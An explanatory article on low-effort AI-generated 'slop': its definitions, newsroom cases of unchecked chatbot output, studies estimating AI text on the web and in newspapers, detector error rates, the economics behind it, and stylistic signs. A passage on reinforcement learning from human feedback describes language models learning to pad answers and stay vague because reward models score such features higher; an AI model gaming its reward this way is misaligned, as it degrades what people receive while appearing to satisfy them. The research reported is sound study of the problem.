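# Low-effort AI-generated content: how to recognise it and what it does to trust

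## What counts as low-effort AI-generated content

Low-effort AI-generated content, commonly called "slop", is text, imagery, audio or video that comes mainly from a generative model (software trained on large amounts of existing material to produce new material) and is published with little or no editing. It includes news articles, books, songs, office reports and many short videos, such as clips of talking cats. People who use the word disagree about exactly what it covers.

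In April 2026 the website Space Daily published an article that opened with the words "Now I have all the verified sources I need," followed by a promise to write the piece with exactly four or five working links. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases at the trade magazine Press Gazette, takes the example from an investigation by the news site Futurism. The words are a chatbot's progress note to its operator, and nobody deleted them, so probably nobody had read even the first line. The rest of the article may have been accurate, but whoever published it could not have known. The site's owner, Brown Brothers Media, admitted that until May 2026 its publications used bylines of people who did not exist, some with invented credentials.

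### From prompt to published piece

An article of this kind starts with a prompt that gives a headline, a length and perhaps the number of links. A language model computes a probability for every word or part of a word that could follow the prompt. It picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A short news story takseveral hundred rounds. If the software around the model can search the web, the search results are added to the same text and influence what comes next. Then a person or a script moves the finished article into the publishing system and adds a byline and a picture.

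The picture often comes from a diffusion model, which has learned from captioned images how to remove visual noise. The model starts with random dots and removes them step by step, guided by the prompt, until an image remains.

Prediction alone does not check whether a sentence is true. A model uses the same calculation to produce the title of a real book and a plausible title for a book that doesn't exist. This is how models come to invent facts, quotations, people or sources, which are called fabrications, though many people call them hallucinations. Web search gives a model better material to work from, but someone still has to check what it produces.

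In a newsroom, several people normally handle a draft before it reaches readers, and low-effort publishing leaves out some or all of them. Reporting is the first thing dropped. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under a single byline at the business site Quartz on October 8, 2026, mostly rewrites of other outlets' stories. Over an eight-hour day, that is about one article every nine minutes, which leaves no time to call sources.

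Checking is the next step to be skipped. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. A freelancer had made it with AI for a syndication company, and the Sun-Times said its own editors had not reviewed the section. Wired, which withdrew a story as an AI fabrication the same month, conceded that the piece had not been properly fact-checked or read by a senior editor. The last step is cutting what should not be there. A Bristol Live post on Facebook in July 2026 ended with a chatbot's offer to come up with alternative headlines, which this step would have caught.

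### The word and its definitions

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, then food waste, then rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace it to about 1400 and Old English words for dung and slime. In archives of the anonymous forum 4chan, they found posters using it from February 2010 to insult films and other culture that seemed lazy and all alike. People began applying the insult to AI images after the release of text-to-image programs such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Cambridge Dictionary added an AI sense in June 2025. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year that December, and The Economist also chose it, as Axios noted in *"Slop" to the top* (2025).

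Merriam-Webster defines slop as "digital content of low quality" that people produce with AI, "usually in quantity". This is the definition most people will meet, but MINT Research points out in the literature review *AI Slop* that it gives no measure of quality. Some of the material that angers editors most is also rather well made. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto publication The Local, investigated a freelance contributor to several outlets and judged an essay in The Guardian to be "a good ChatGPT piece". He added that it had no value to him if no person had created it. Merriam-Webster's definition hardly covers that essay, and it excludes human writing, however bad. Cambridge's definition is broader, covering very low-quality internet content, "especially" when AI made it.

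The programmer Simon Willison faults the act of sharing. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, Willison (2024) cited a remark by the online poster deepfates that "slop" was becoming for AI output what "spam" is for email. He applied the word only to content that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". His example was an AI-generated travel guide from Microsoft that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights. In *41 posts tagged "slop"*, he shortens the test to whether the content is both unrequested and unreviewed.

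Of these two conditions, "unrequested" is the weaker. A manager who asks for a report and receives a chatbot's unread output did request it. Most of what appears in a social media feed is unrequested, whoever made it, and some of the AI material there is very popular. Li and Banks describe a one-minute AI saga about a jilted ginger cat that had 186.5 million views. *Slop is text you haven't read, not text you haven't written* (Dwyer, 2026) keeps only the other condition, as its title suggests. But under either definition, an AI draft stops being slop once somebody has reviewed it, even if the review was poor and left the errors in.

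Under a third definition, slop is content that "takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". Willison (2026) quoted the line from a Bluesky user called Neurotica, who was complaining about a colleague sending raw chatbot output. Furze explains the definition's appeal in *The Effort Economy of Slop*. A writer who revises a sentence six times spares the reader some trouble. With AI, the writer's effort falls close to zero, while the reader has to check for fabrications and work out whether anyone understood the subject.

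That test fits the office memo well but pictures badly, because looking at an image takes less effort than typing the prompt for it. It also depends on how much effort the work took, which readers cannot see. Furze (*What is AI slop?*) ran three informal polls on LinkedIn, with about 450 votes in all, mostly from educators. In one, 54 percent chose low effort as the reason slop is bad, but commenters objected that a person can labour for days on something worthless or jot down a useful note in a minute. Furze's revised definition therefore refers to the effort that the reader *believes* the work took. This describes more accurately what readers do, but it means that a careful writer with a bland style can produce slop without using AI.

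In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue that slop has social value, and they doubt that any strict definition of it will work. They instead describe a family resemblance, meaning features that typical cases share without a sharp boundary around them. Typical slop has *superficial competence*, which means it looks skilfully made but has little underneath. It shows *asymmetric effort*, because it took far less work than a person would have needed to make the same thing without AI (Neurotica's comparison is with the reader instead). It also has *mass producibility*, because it suits large-scale production and distribution.

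Two of these features apply to nearly everything people make with AI, including a draft that its author then spends a week correcting. *The term "AI slop" is sloppy* adds that standards for effort and competence change. Filters, stock music and automatic captions also made competent-looking work easy to produce, and few people call an ordinary phone-edited video slop. Kommers and colleagues can fairly reply that they never promised a boundary, but without one they have no way to settle a disputed case.

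Li and Banks analysed 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, dated January 2023 to October 2025. Users complained about merged bodies, garbled signs, nonsensical plots, invented facts, and cruelty, often to animals. They also disagreed about whether good AI work counted as slop. From this analysis, Li and Banks define slop as AI-generated content that has defects in the content itself, that platforms help to spread, and that is "audience-contested", meaning that people disagree about whether it is slop. The sample consists of people who already use the word, mostly on forums about video and images, so it is weak evidence about text.

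### Measuring slop in text

For text the most careful attempt is Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. They began by asking 19 people to define slop and list its characteristics. Six worked in natural language processing and five in writing; the others came from machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Eleven had met the term before. The researchers sorted the answers into seven codes, each a kind of fault:

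- **Density**: many words for little information.
- **Relevance**: text that misses the question or task. Their example is a runner who asks how to improve a marathon time and gets a paragraph on the health benefits of running.
- **Factuality**: wrong or invented claims.
- **Bias**: mostly a missing point of view where the text needs one, such as a film review without an opinion.
- **Structure**: repetition and formula.
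- **Coherence**: sentences or arguments that do not hang together.
- **Tone**: unnatural, wordy, over-complex or generic language.

Five professional copy-editors tried out the scheme, and three of them went on to the main study. Each read 71 news articles and 41 short answers to real search queries. The news set mixed human-written articles with AI versions of them, some generated with prompts to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The editors' guide told them that a text was not sloppy just because they recognised it as AI-written, and that human writing could be sloppy too. After reading each text, they gave a yes-or-no verdict on the whole text, then highlighted and coded the faulty passages.

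All three editors judged the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could measure agreement. One measure was Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which two editors agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On the overall verdict, the three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is uncommon, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this, was still no more than 0.21.

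The three experienced editors agreed much more about which passages were bad than about whether an article as a whole was slop. Depending on the pair, between 64 and 80 percent of what one editor highlighted overlapped with another's highlights. These figures aren't corrected for chance, and one editor marked more than three times as many passages per news article as another, so some of the overlap is luck.

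Shaib and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how each fault changes the odds of a "yes" verdict. All seven codes raised the odds, with relevance having the largest coefficient (0.06), just ahead of density and tone (0.05 each). The order changed with the kind of text. Factual and structural faults mattered most in the short answers, while in news the editors reacted more to tone, coherence, padding and irrelevance. The faults that most make a text feel like slop also seem to depend most on who is reading. Relevance and tone were among the codes the editors agreed on least (AC1 of 0.24 for both), while agreement was highest on factuality (0.75).

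The researchers also gave three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, the same guide as the editors. The models labelled between 3 and 8 percent of texts as slop, compared with about 35 percent for the editors, and caught at most 12 percent of the texts that the editors had called slop. The models' agreement with the editors was close to chance (a kappa of about zero), but so was the editors' agreement with one another, which left the models no shared standard to match. The passages that GPT-5 highlighted are better evidence of failure. When asked about one code at a time, it largely found faults in the same articles as the editors but marked different passages. Simpler statistics on sentence structure predicted the editors' verdict a little better than chance. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

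### Origin, effort and quality

Much of the trouble with these definitions comes from using one word for three properties. *Origin* is who or what made the content. *Effort* here means how much a person checked it before release. *Quality* is how good it is for its purpose. The three often go together, as they seem to have done at Space Daily, but in many published cases they do not.

Two opinion columns from August 2026, both in Tobitt's list, show how differently editors treat the use of AI. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write a piece for The Wall Street Journal, and the detection program Pangram rated it 100 percent AI. He said that he had rejected some of the tool's suggestions and that the message was his own. The paper's opinion editor defended it as his "genuine opinion". The Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann used AI to condense a longer draft for the Financial Times,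 which put a notice on the column because its rules forbid AI in the writing process. A journalism academic called the column "AI slop" on social media, but the complaint was about style and origin. Condensing one's own draft is closer to AI-assisted content (human work that a model has edited, translated or partly drafted) than to anything on Space Daily. In Tobitt's account, nobody points to a factual error in either column.

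AI-generated content can be poor even when people put work into it. In late 2022, editors at the technology site CNET outlined 77 short finance explainers, had an AI tool draft them, and expanded and edited the drafts. CNET later corrected 41 of the 77, though its editor-in-chief said only a small number needed substantial changes.

Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, says his book *The Future of Truth* went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, yet it still contained 26 faulty quotations. By his account, he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and at some point the software altered quotations. Editors caught clumsy errors, such as dead links, but missed some that read smoothly. Rosenbaum is defending his own book, but the pattern is believable. It shows why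 hours of work are a poor measure of effort, since the quotations needed someone to compare each one with its source.

Work made without AI can fail in the same ways. The experts Shaib and colleagues surveyed gave rambling prose, marketing copy and hasty, thoughtless replies as examples of human slop.

Readers have little besides the finished piece to go on. They can judge its quality at least partly, but they have to infer whether AI produced it. They mostly can't see how much effort went into it, unless a chatbot's note was left in the first line.

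### How to count a detector's mistakes

Judgements about whether AI made something can mistake human work for AI-generated content or the reverse, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. In a hypothetical example, a detector (software that estimates whether AI made an item) might examine 1,000 articles, of which 100 are AI-generated.

| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human | Total |
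|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human-made | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of AI-generated items that the detector catches, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. (Shaib and colleagues report this measure for slop as "recall".) The *false positive rate* is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 percent. The *base rate* is the share of AI-generated items in the pool, here 10 percent. The same measures work for a human judge. Overall accuracy in the table is 94.5 percent, only 4.5 points higher than a judge would score by calling every article human and so catching no AI-generated ones.

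The share of flagged articles that really are AI-generated matters most to a writer under suspicion. In the table it is 90 of 135, or two thirds, so a third of the flagged articles were written by humans. If only 20 of 1,000 articles are AI-generated, the same detector correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 human ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags are false.

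## How much of it is published, by whom and why

Researchers estimate how much AI-generated text is on the web by running a detector over a large sample of pages. Two teams did this in 2026 with the same detector and the same archive of webpages. One flagged 10 percent of its pages, while the other put the share at about 24 percent. Much of the gap exists because the teams counted different things.

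The archive is Common Crawl, a nonprofit project that saves a copy of the public web about once a month, averaging about 2.7 billion pages each time. Its software cannot access apps or pages behind logins, and it misses many of the large social media platforms. The estimates therefore cover text on ordinary websites and don't measure how much of a Facebook or TikTok feed is AI-generated.

### Two estimates for the web

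For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, dating from January 2021 to July 2026. They scored the text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated) using Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram Labs, and counted any page scoring at least 0.2 as written or substantially edited by AI. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of the sampled pages reached that score.

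Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the share was 35 percent. Dolezal and colleagues got the same figure for newly published websites, using a different archive. If the dated pages were typical of the web and nearly all AI-generated pages were recent, the two Pew figures would mean that a little under 30 percent of the archive dates from after ChatGPT's release. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, so the 35 percent figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages, and news articles and blog posts are probably overrepresented among them.

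Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a much larger sample of 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 web domains. The sample covers all languages and 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, roughly 80 English words, and left out menus and login screens. They estimate that 23.6 percent of the remaining pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

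### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Pew's figures are raw: they give the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues corrected theirs for the detector's errors. The basic method is simple. Flagged pages consist of the AI-generated pages that the detector catches and the human ones that it flags by mistake. Anyone who knows both error rates can therefore work back to the true share:

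true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10 percent of pages and has a false positive rate of 1 percent and a sensitivity of 60 percent. The true share of AI-generated pages is then (10 − 1) / (60 − 1), or about 15 percent. Out of 1,000 pages, about 153 would be AI-generated, and the detector would catch 92 of them. It would also flag 8 of the 847 human pages, for a total of 100 flagged pages.

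The 10 percent and the 1 percent in this example match Pew's study, where Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. The 60 percent sensitivity is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 80 percent, the true share would be about 11 percent, and at 40 percent it would be 23 percent.

Correcting for detection errors can also lower an estimate. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of old English-only pages and caught 72 percent of the AI-generated texts in one English test collection. With those error rates, if 10 percent of pages were flagged, about 8 percent would actually be AI-generated.

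Because the error rates vary so much, the team estimated them separately for pages grouped by language, length, type of web address and how well connected the site is. To measure false positives, they used 30 snapshots from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web. Pangram's commercial detector, which makes fewer mistakes, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from that period, so the free version's flags there were almost certainly errors. The free version flagged 28.5 percent of the pages tagged as bilingual, an especially high rate. To measure how much AI-generated text the free version catches, the team used collections of texts of known origin. Outside English, it caught only 36 percent of the AI-generated ones. The team then combined these estimates in a statistical model that weighted each group of pages by its share of the archive.

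The model's 95 percent interval for August 2026 is 22.9 to 24.4 percent, which understates the real uncertainty. Researchers have no large set of recent webpages known to be written by humans, so a rise in flagged pages after 2022 could mean more AI-generated text or more false positives, perhaps because people have begun to write more like chatbots. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detector's error rates changed once, at the start of 2022, and then stayed the same. Across 15 versions of the model with this assumption, their estimate stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. In a small trial, they let the false positive rate change from one snapshot to the next, and the estimate ranged from 9 to 22 percent.

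The team also ran a second detector, Binoculars, which works differently, on all pages containing English. It did little better than chance on real webpages, so their estimate depends almost entirely on Pangram's software, as Pew's does. Pangram gave the team free research credits, though the researchers say the company did not direct their decisions.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Pages counted | Corrected for detector error? | Share with AI text |
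|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | English-language, any age | No | 10% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | English-language, dated after ChatGPT's release | No | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | All languages, any age, at least 500 characters | Yes | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | English only, any age, at least 500 characters | Yes | 32.8% |

Pew's two figures differ because one covers pages of all ages and the other covers only new pages. The share among all pages is closer to what a reader might come across on the web, while the share among new pages better reflects how people write now. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the company Graphite, which found that the AI share of new English-language articles levelled off at nearly half between early 2025 and early 2026. Even when the share among new pages is steady, the overall share rises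 as new pages are added to the old ones.

The gap between the two studies is wider when only English pages are compared. Pew looked only at English, and the other study found nearly twice the AI share in English-only pages (32.8 percent) as in pages with no English (17.0 percent). For English pages of any age, Pew's figure is 10 percent and the other study's is 33 percent.

Some of that gap comes from the correction and some from the choice of pages. Pew included short pages and did not separate the main text from everything around it. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of English pages if they did the same. Pew's 10 percent is below that range, although they say the range "brackets" it, so part of the gap remains unexplained. The teams also used different cut-off scores, which may account for some of the rest.

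Both teams counted AI-edited text as well as fully AI-written text, and this choice greatly affects the result. In a test on essays and scientific texts that people had co-written with a language model, Open Pangram flagged 94 percent and Binoculars 34 percent. A web survey that relied on Binoculars would probably miss most co-written pages.

These figures all count AI text regardless of how much effort went into it. A dog walker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a price list and then checks it adds one page to the total, and so does a content farm (a site that publishes large amounts of cheap material to attract clicks) that posts an article nobody has read. The share of AI-generated slop could therefore be anywhere below the share of AI text.

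### Which sites use it

The teams agree much more closely about where AI text appears. Bestvater and colleagues flagged about one in ten .com pages in 2026, half that share on .org, and about 1 percent on .edu and .gov. The corrected shares in the larger study are higher but follow nearly the same order: 29.5 percent for .com, 14.6 percent for .org, and about 6 percent for .edu and .gov.

Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the other sites that link to them. The top group has about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 11.6 percent of its pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share rises steadily down the ranking to 27.5 percent in the lowest group, which holds nine tenths of all domains. Differences in language, page length and type of address explain almost none of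 this increase.

The two lowest groups account for 79 percent of the growth since December 2021. They include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a French roofing contractor and many other small businesses, clubs and personal sites. Owners like these rarely employ a writer, and a chatbot gives them a presentable page for almost nothing. Much of the AI text on the web may therefore come from people who sell something other than writing.

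Pages with 300 words or more were about twice as likely to contain AI text as pages with fewer than 150. This result is less certain, because the team assumed that the detector catches the same share of AI text at every length. Detectors generally do worse on short texts, so the real difference may be smaller.

### The audit of American newspapers

Newspapers are a better place to look for carelessness, because somebody is supposed to check each article. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram's commercial detector flagged 9.1 percent of them, 5.2 percent as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mix of human and AI writing.

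Pangram Labs is among the institutions listed on the paper, and two of its authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote the company's technical report on the detector. The paper's main false-positive rate for news, 0.001 percent, comes from a post by Emi on the company's blog. The researchers' own check found a higher rate of 0.1 percent, with the detector flagging 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 articles it flagged in the audit would be false positives.

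The researchers gave GPTZero, a detector from another company, 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero labelled 490 of the first group human, but it also labelled 108 of the second group human. The researchers think the two programs treat partly AI-written text differently. The 9.1 percent figure also doesn't correct for AI-generated articles that Pangram missed.

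#### Local and national papers

The detector flagged 1.7 percent of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. The researchers had circulation figures, mostly from 2019, for only about half of the articles. The gap is narrower when averaged by newspaper instead of by article, with 8.5 percent at smaller papers and 5.0 percent at the very large ones. Many local papers have few staff, and the researchers suggest that large papers also have stricter rules on automation.

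Weather had the highest average AI-likelihood score of any topic (27.7 percent), while war and crime scored about 4 and 5 percent. A weather report turns a table of numbers into sentences, and publishers automated this kind of writing long before ChatGPT. Such a report may be entirely AI-generated and still give readers what they need.

The detector flagged 31 percent of non-English articles for AI use, against 8 percent of English ones, the reverse of the pattern on the web as a whole. Most of the flagged non-English articles were in Spanish. To test whether machine translation was misleading the detector, the researchers used a language model to translate 300 articles into 12 languages. The translations mostly received lower AI scores than the originals, so false alarms from translation are unlikely to explain the difference. However, newsrooms may be using AI to produce Spanish versions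 of their English stories.

#### Opinion and news

The researchers also compared opinion articles with news at The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal over the same summer. The detector flagged 4.6 percent of the opinion articles and 0.7 percent of the news. The gap was widest at the Post (5.5 percent of opinion and 0.6 percent of news) and narrowest at the Times (2.9 percent and 1.8 percent). In both categories, about 86 percent of the flagged articles were mixed.

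Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, including politicians, executives and scientists. The rate among the papers' regular columnists was below 0.5 percent. Guest writers often have little time and little practice at writing columns, and some see nothing wrong with using AI. Stanley Druckenmiller, the investor whose column The Wall Street Journal defended, said he uses AI to write "for the same reason I use a calculator", according to Tobitt.

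Some reporters have also come to rely on AI. Russell and colleagues traced the work of ten who had several articles flagged in the audit. The detector flagged almost nothing they wrote before ChatGPT, 16 percent of their articles in 2023 and 40 percent in 2025. The researchers picked these ten because they were heavy users, so the figures can't be generalised to other reporters, but they show how quickly a reporter's habits can change.

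#### Disclosure and errors

Newspapers seldom tell readers about their use of AI. The researchers read 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven mentioned AI. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. Twelve allowed AI under certain conditions, and two banned it, although the detector had flagged an article from each of those two.

The researchers checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one fabrication, typically an invented quotation, a wrong statistic or a misdated event, in 41 of the AI-generated articles, and errors of the same kind in 5 of the human-written ones. Because the samples are small, the 95 percent intervals are wide, at about 32 to 51 percent for the AI-generated articles and 2 to 11 percent for the human-written ones, but the gap is far too large to be due to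 chance.

Part of the difference between the two groups may come from the newsrooms themselves. Heavy users of AI tend to be small newspapers, which might make more mistakes with any method, and the researchers did not match the groups by newspaper or topic. But each fabrication in print is one that nobody caught, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring low effort. The check did not cover mixed articles, where a reporter may have asked a model only to polish some paragraphs.

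If the same rates held across the whole collection, about 4,000 AI-generated articles from that summer would contain a fabrication, and about 8,500 human-written articles would contain a comparable error. The human-written total is higher because there were 17 times as many of those articles, but it is very rough, since it comes from just five articles. An AI-generated article is much more likely to be wrong, but a reader who trusts everything written by a person will still encounter many errors.

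### Why it pays

A website with advertising earns a small amount each time somebody opens a page. If advertisers pay $5 per thousand page views, an article that costs $100 to commission from a freelancer needs 20,000 views to cover its cost. An AI-generated article that costs $1, including the time needed to post it, needs only 200. These prices are hypothetical, but the AI-generated article needs far fewer views whenever AI is much cheaper than a writer.

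If an editor who earns $30 an hour spends 15 minutes checking the AI-generated article, its cost rises from $1 to $8.50, and it needs 1,700 views instead of 200 to break even. Checking is then most of the cost, so a publisher that wants to save money will cut it first. Cheap articles also let publishers guess what will attract readers, because a publisher with a thousand articles needs only a few of them to do well.

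**Quartz** still puts a person's name on its articles. Waugh counted the 52 stories published under one byline in a single day, and describes their author as a digital marketing expert who "appears to be making heavy use of AI". If that person cost the company $300 a day, each story would cost less than $6 and need about 1,150 views to break even at the same advertising rate. A reporter on the same pay who wrote two stories a day would need 30,000 views for each. Most of the 52 stories were rewrites of news that other newsrooms had already paid to report. The method can spread only so far, because somebody still has to do that reporting.

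Newspaper chains face similar financial trade-offs but make different choices about AI. In the audit by Russell and colleagues, the detector flagged more than 15 percent of articles at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and less than 1 percent at those owned by Hearst and Nash Holdings. Some owners see AI mainly as a way to cut costs, while others worry about their reputation.

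Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com and other regional news sites, seems to use AI heavily for some subjects. The detector flagged 81 percent of its weather reports. Cleveland.com publishes some stories under the byline "Express Desk". Tobitt quotes the site's explanation that the desk uses AI tools and that staff review and edit the results. If staff do this properly, the stories are AI-generated or AI-assisted but can hardly be called slop.

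*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how Brown Brothers Media, the owner of Space Daily, bought established publications on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business and filled them with AI-generated articles to draw readers from Google and other platforms. By the reporters' count, the company published many thousands of these articles a month. Former insiders told the reporters that it had dismissed a large part of its writing staff in 2024 as it adopted generative AI.

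Along with the web address, the new owner gets a name that readers may know and years of links from other sites. Search engines use links like these to judge how important a site is, so new articles there are more likely to be seen than the same articles on an unknown site. The links stay in place when the site's standards change, so a high position in a ranking like the one Visokay and colleagues used may reflect the work of people who left long ago.

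In 2025 the company said that its network had passed 50 million page views a month. Outsiders cannot easily verify this. If it was true, and advertisers paid the hypothetical $5 per thousand views, the sites would have brought in about $250,000 a month before paying for hosting, the remaining staff and the publications the company bought.

Justin Brown, one of the three brothers, called the invented bylines wrong and said the company was correcting or removing the older articles, according to Tobitt. The company also said AI now assists with research and drafting, and human editors review and approve each article before publication. Futurism's reporters doubted this. They found articles that still appeared to be fully AI-generated, including personal essays under the byline of an "editorial team". Some bylines that seemed to belong to real people appeared on an implausible number of stories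 each week.

The company deleted large amounts of material once Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) began asking questions. On September 30, 2026, thirteen days after their investigation came out, they reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company had stopped publishing altogether, "for now, at least".

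## Signs in wording and structure

Most readers don't have a detector available, so they judge a text by how it reads. They look for signs, meaning features that appear more often in AI-generated text than in human writing. A sign can justify suspicion, but it doesn't prove where a text came from or show whether anyone checked it.

The best-known list is Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, which volunteers maintain to help other editors find AI-generated material in the encyclopedia. They illustrate the signs with passages from real articles, drafts and discussions, and revise the list as models change. In the October 2026 version, they warn that blogs, editorials and fan fiction have many of the same features, because language models learned from human writing. They also warn that the signs are only clues to less visible problems, so removing them without fixing the problems makes the text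 harder to catch. Under Wikipedia's rule for quickly deleting AI-generated pages, editors can use only the most objective evidence, such as leftover chatbot text, not style alone.

### Where the common style comes from

A language model produces probable wording, which tends to suit many subjects. In an example from the Wikipedia volunteers, "the inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". The new description is more flattering but vaguer, because it fits thousands of people instead of one.

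Chatbots use certain words far more than the people whose writing they learned from, and prediction alone doesn't explain why. According to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek and Ward (2025) suggest in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* that the cause lies in a later stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage, people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they like better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each answer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

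A standard formula turns two scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73 percent. The reward model is trained on which answer people chose, without their reasons. If people often choose longer answers because those are more complete, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model can then score higher by padding its answers.

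*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For a question about the benefits of exercise, one answer might give them in a sentence and the other in a numbered list. Other pairs tested length, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Four reward models and three commercial chatbots judged the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models chose the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 percent. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases.

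People share some of these preferences. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a structured format, human annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. People in the experiment also mostly agreed with the reward models about lists, but disagreed with them more than half the time about vagueness and jargon. The researchers suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so annotators may have penalised them less. This evidence suggests that chatbots use lists because people like them, while their vagueness is due more to reward models' mistakes. However, all four reward models were trained on the same data, and those used for commercial chatbots may have different faults.

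When many people pass their drafts through the same few models, their writing becomes more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that the variation in complexity among texts on online platforms fell sharply when ChatGPT launched and was lower afterwards.

### Inflated importance and vague sources

Chatbots often claim that ordinary facts are significant. In the Wikipedia volunteers' collection, a 2024 edit about the Statistical Institute of Catalonia describes its founding as "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Another, about the town of Bacnotan in the Philippines, presents a change of spelling as a sign of "the enduring legacy of the community's resistance". Such statements are easy to produce because they fit nearly any institution or town, and few sources could contradict them.

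Vague attribution has a similar cause. An edit from June 2025 states that a river in China "is of interest to researchers and conservationists" but names none. A model can write this about any river without knowing who has studied it. Chatbots also exaggerate agreement, for instance by attributing a view to "scholars" while citing only one.

Since 2025, AI-generated Wikipedia edits have often named their sources and exaggerated their importance. An edit about a pancake restaurant in Adelaide said that ABC News had mentioned it in reports of incidents nearby, "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue". The reference for this did not exist. Wikipedia articles generally need evidence that independent sources have covered the subject, and the site's volunteers think that models confuse the content of an article with the argument for accepting it.

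In 2026, one of the most common signs is vague wording about how a person is connected to something. A model may write that a professor who taught science at a university "was connected with science education" there, or that a chief executive was "associated with leadership" of the company. Such phrases are probably common because they remain true whatever the connection was.

### Stock words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues measured the rise of chatbot vocabulary in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each word, they extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 to predict what share of abstracts would contain it in 2024, then compared this with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in 28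 times as many abstracts as predicted, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many.

The pandemic had also changed scientists' vocabulary, but mainly by giving them new things to name. In 2021 the researchers found 190 unusually common words, nearly all of them about content, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 they found 454, of which 379 were style words, mostly verbs. A new disease wouldn't explain why scientists used words like "underscore" more often.

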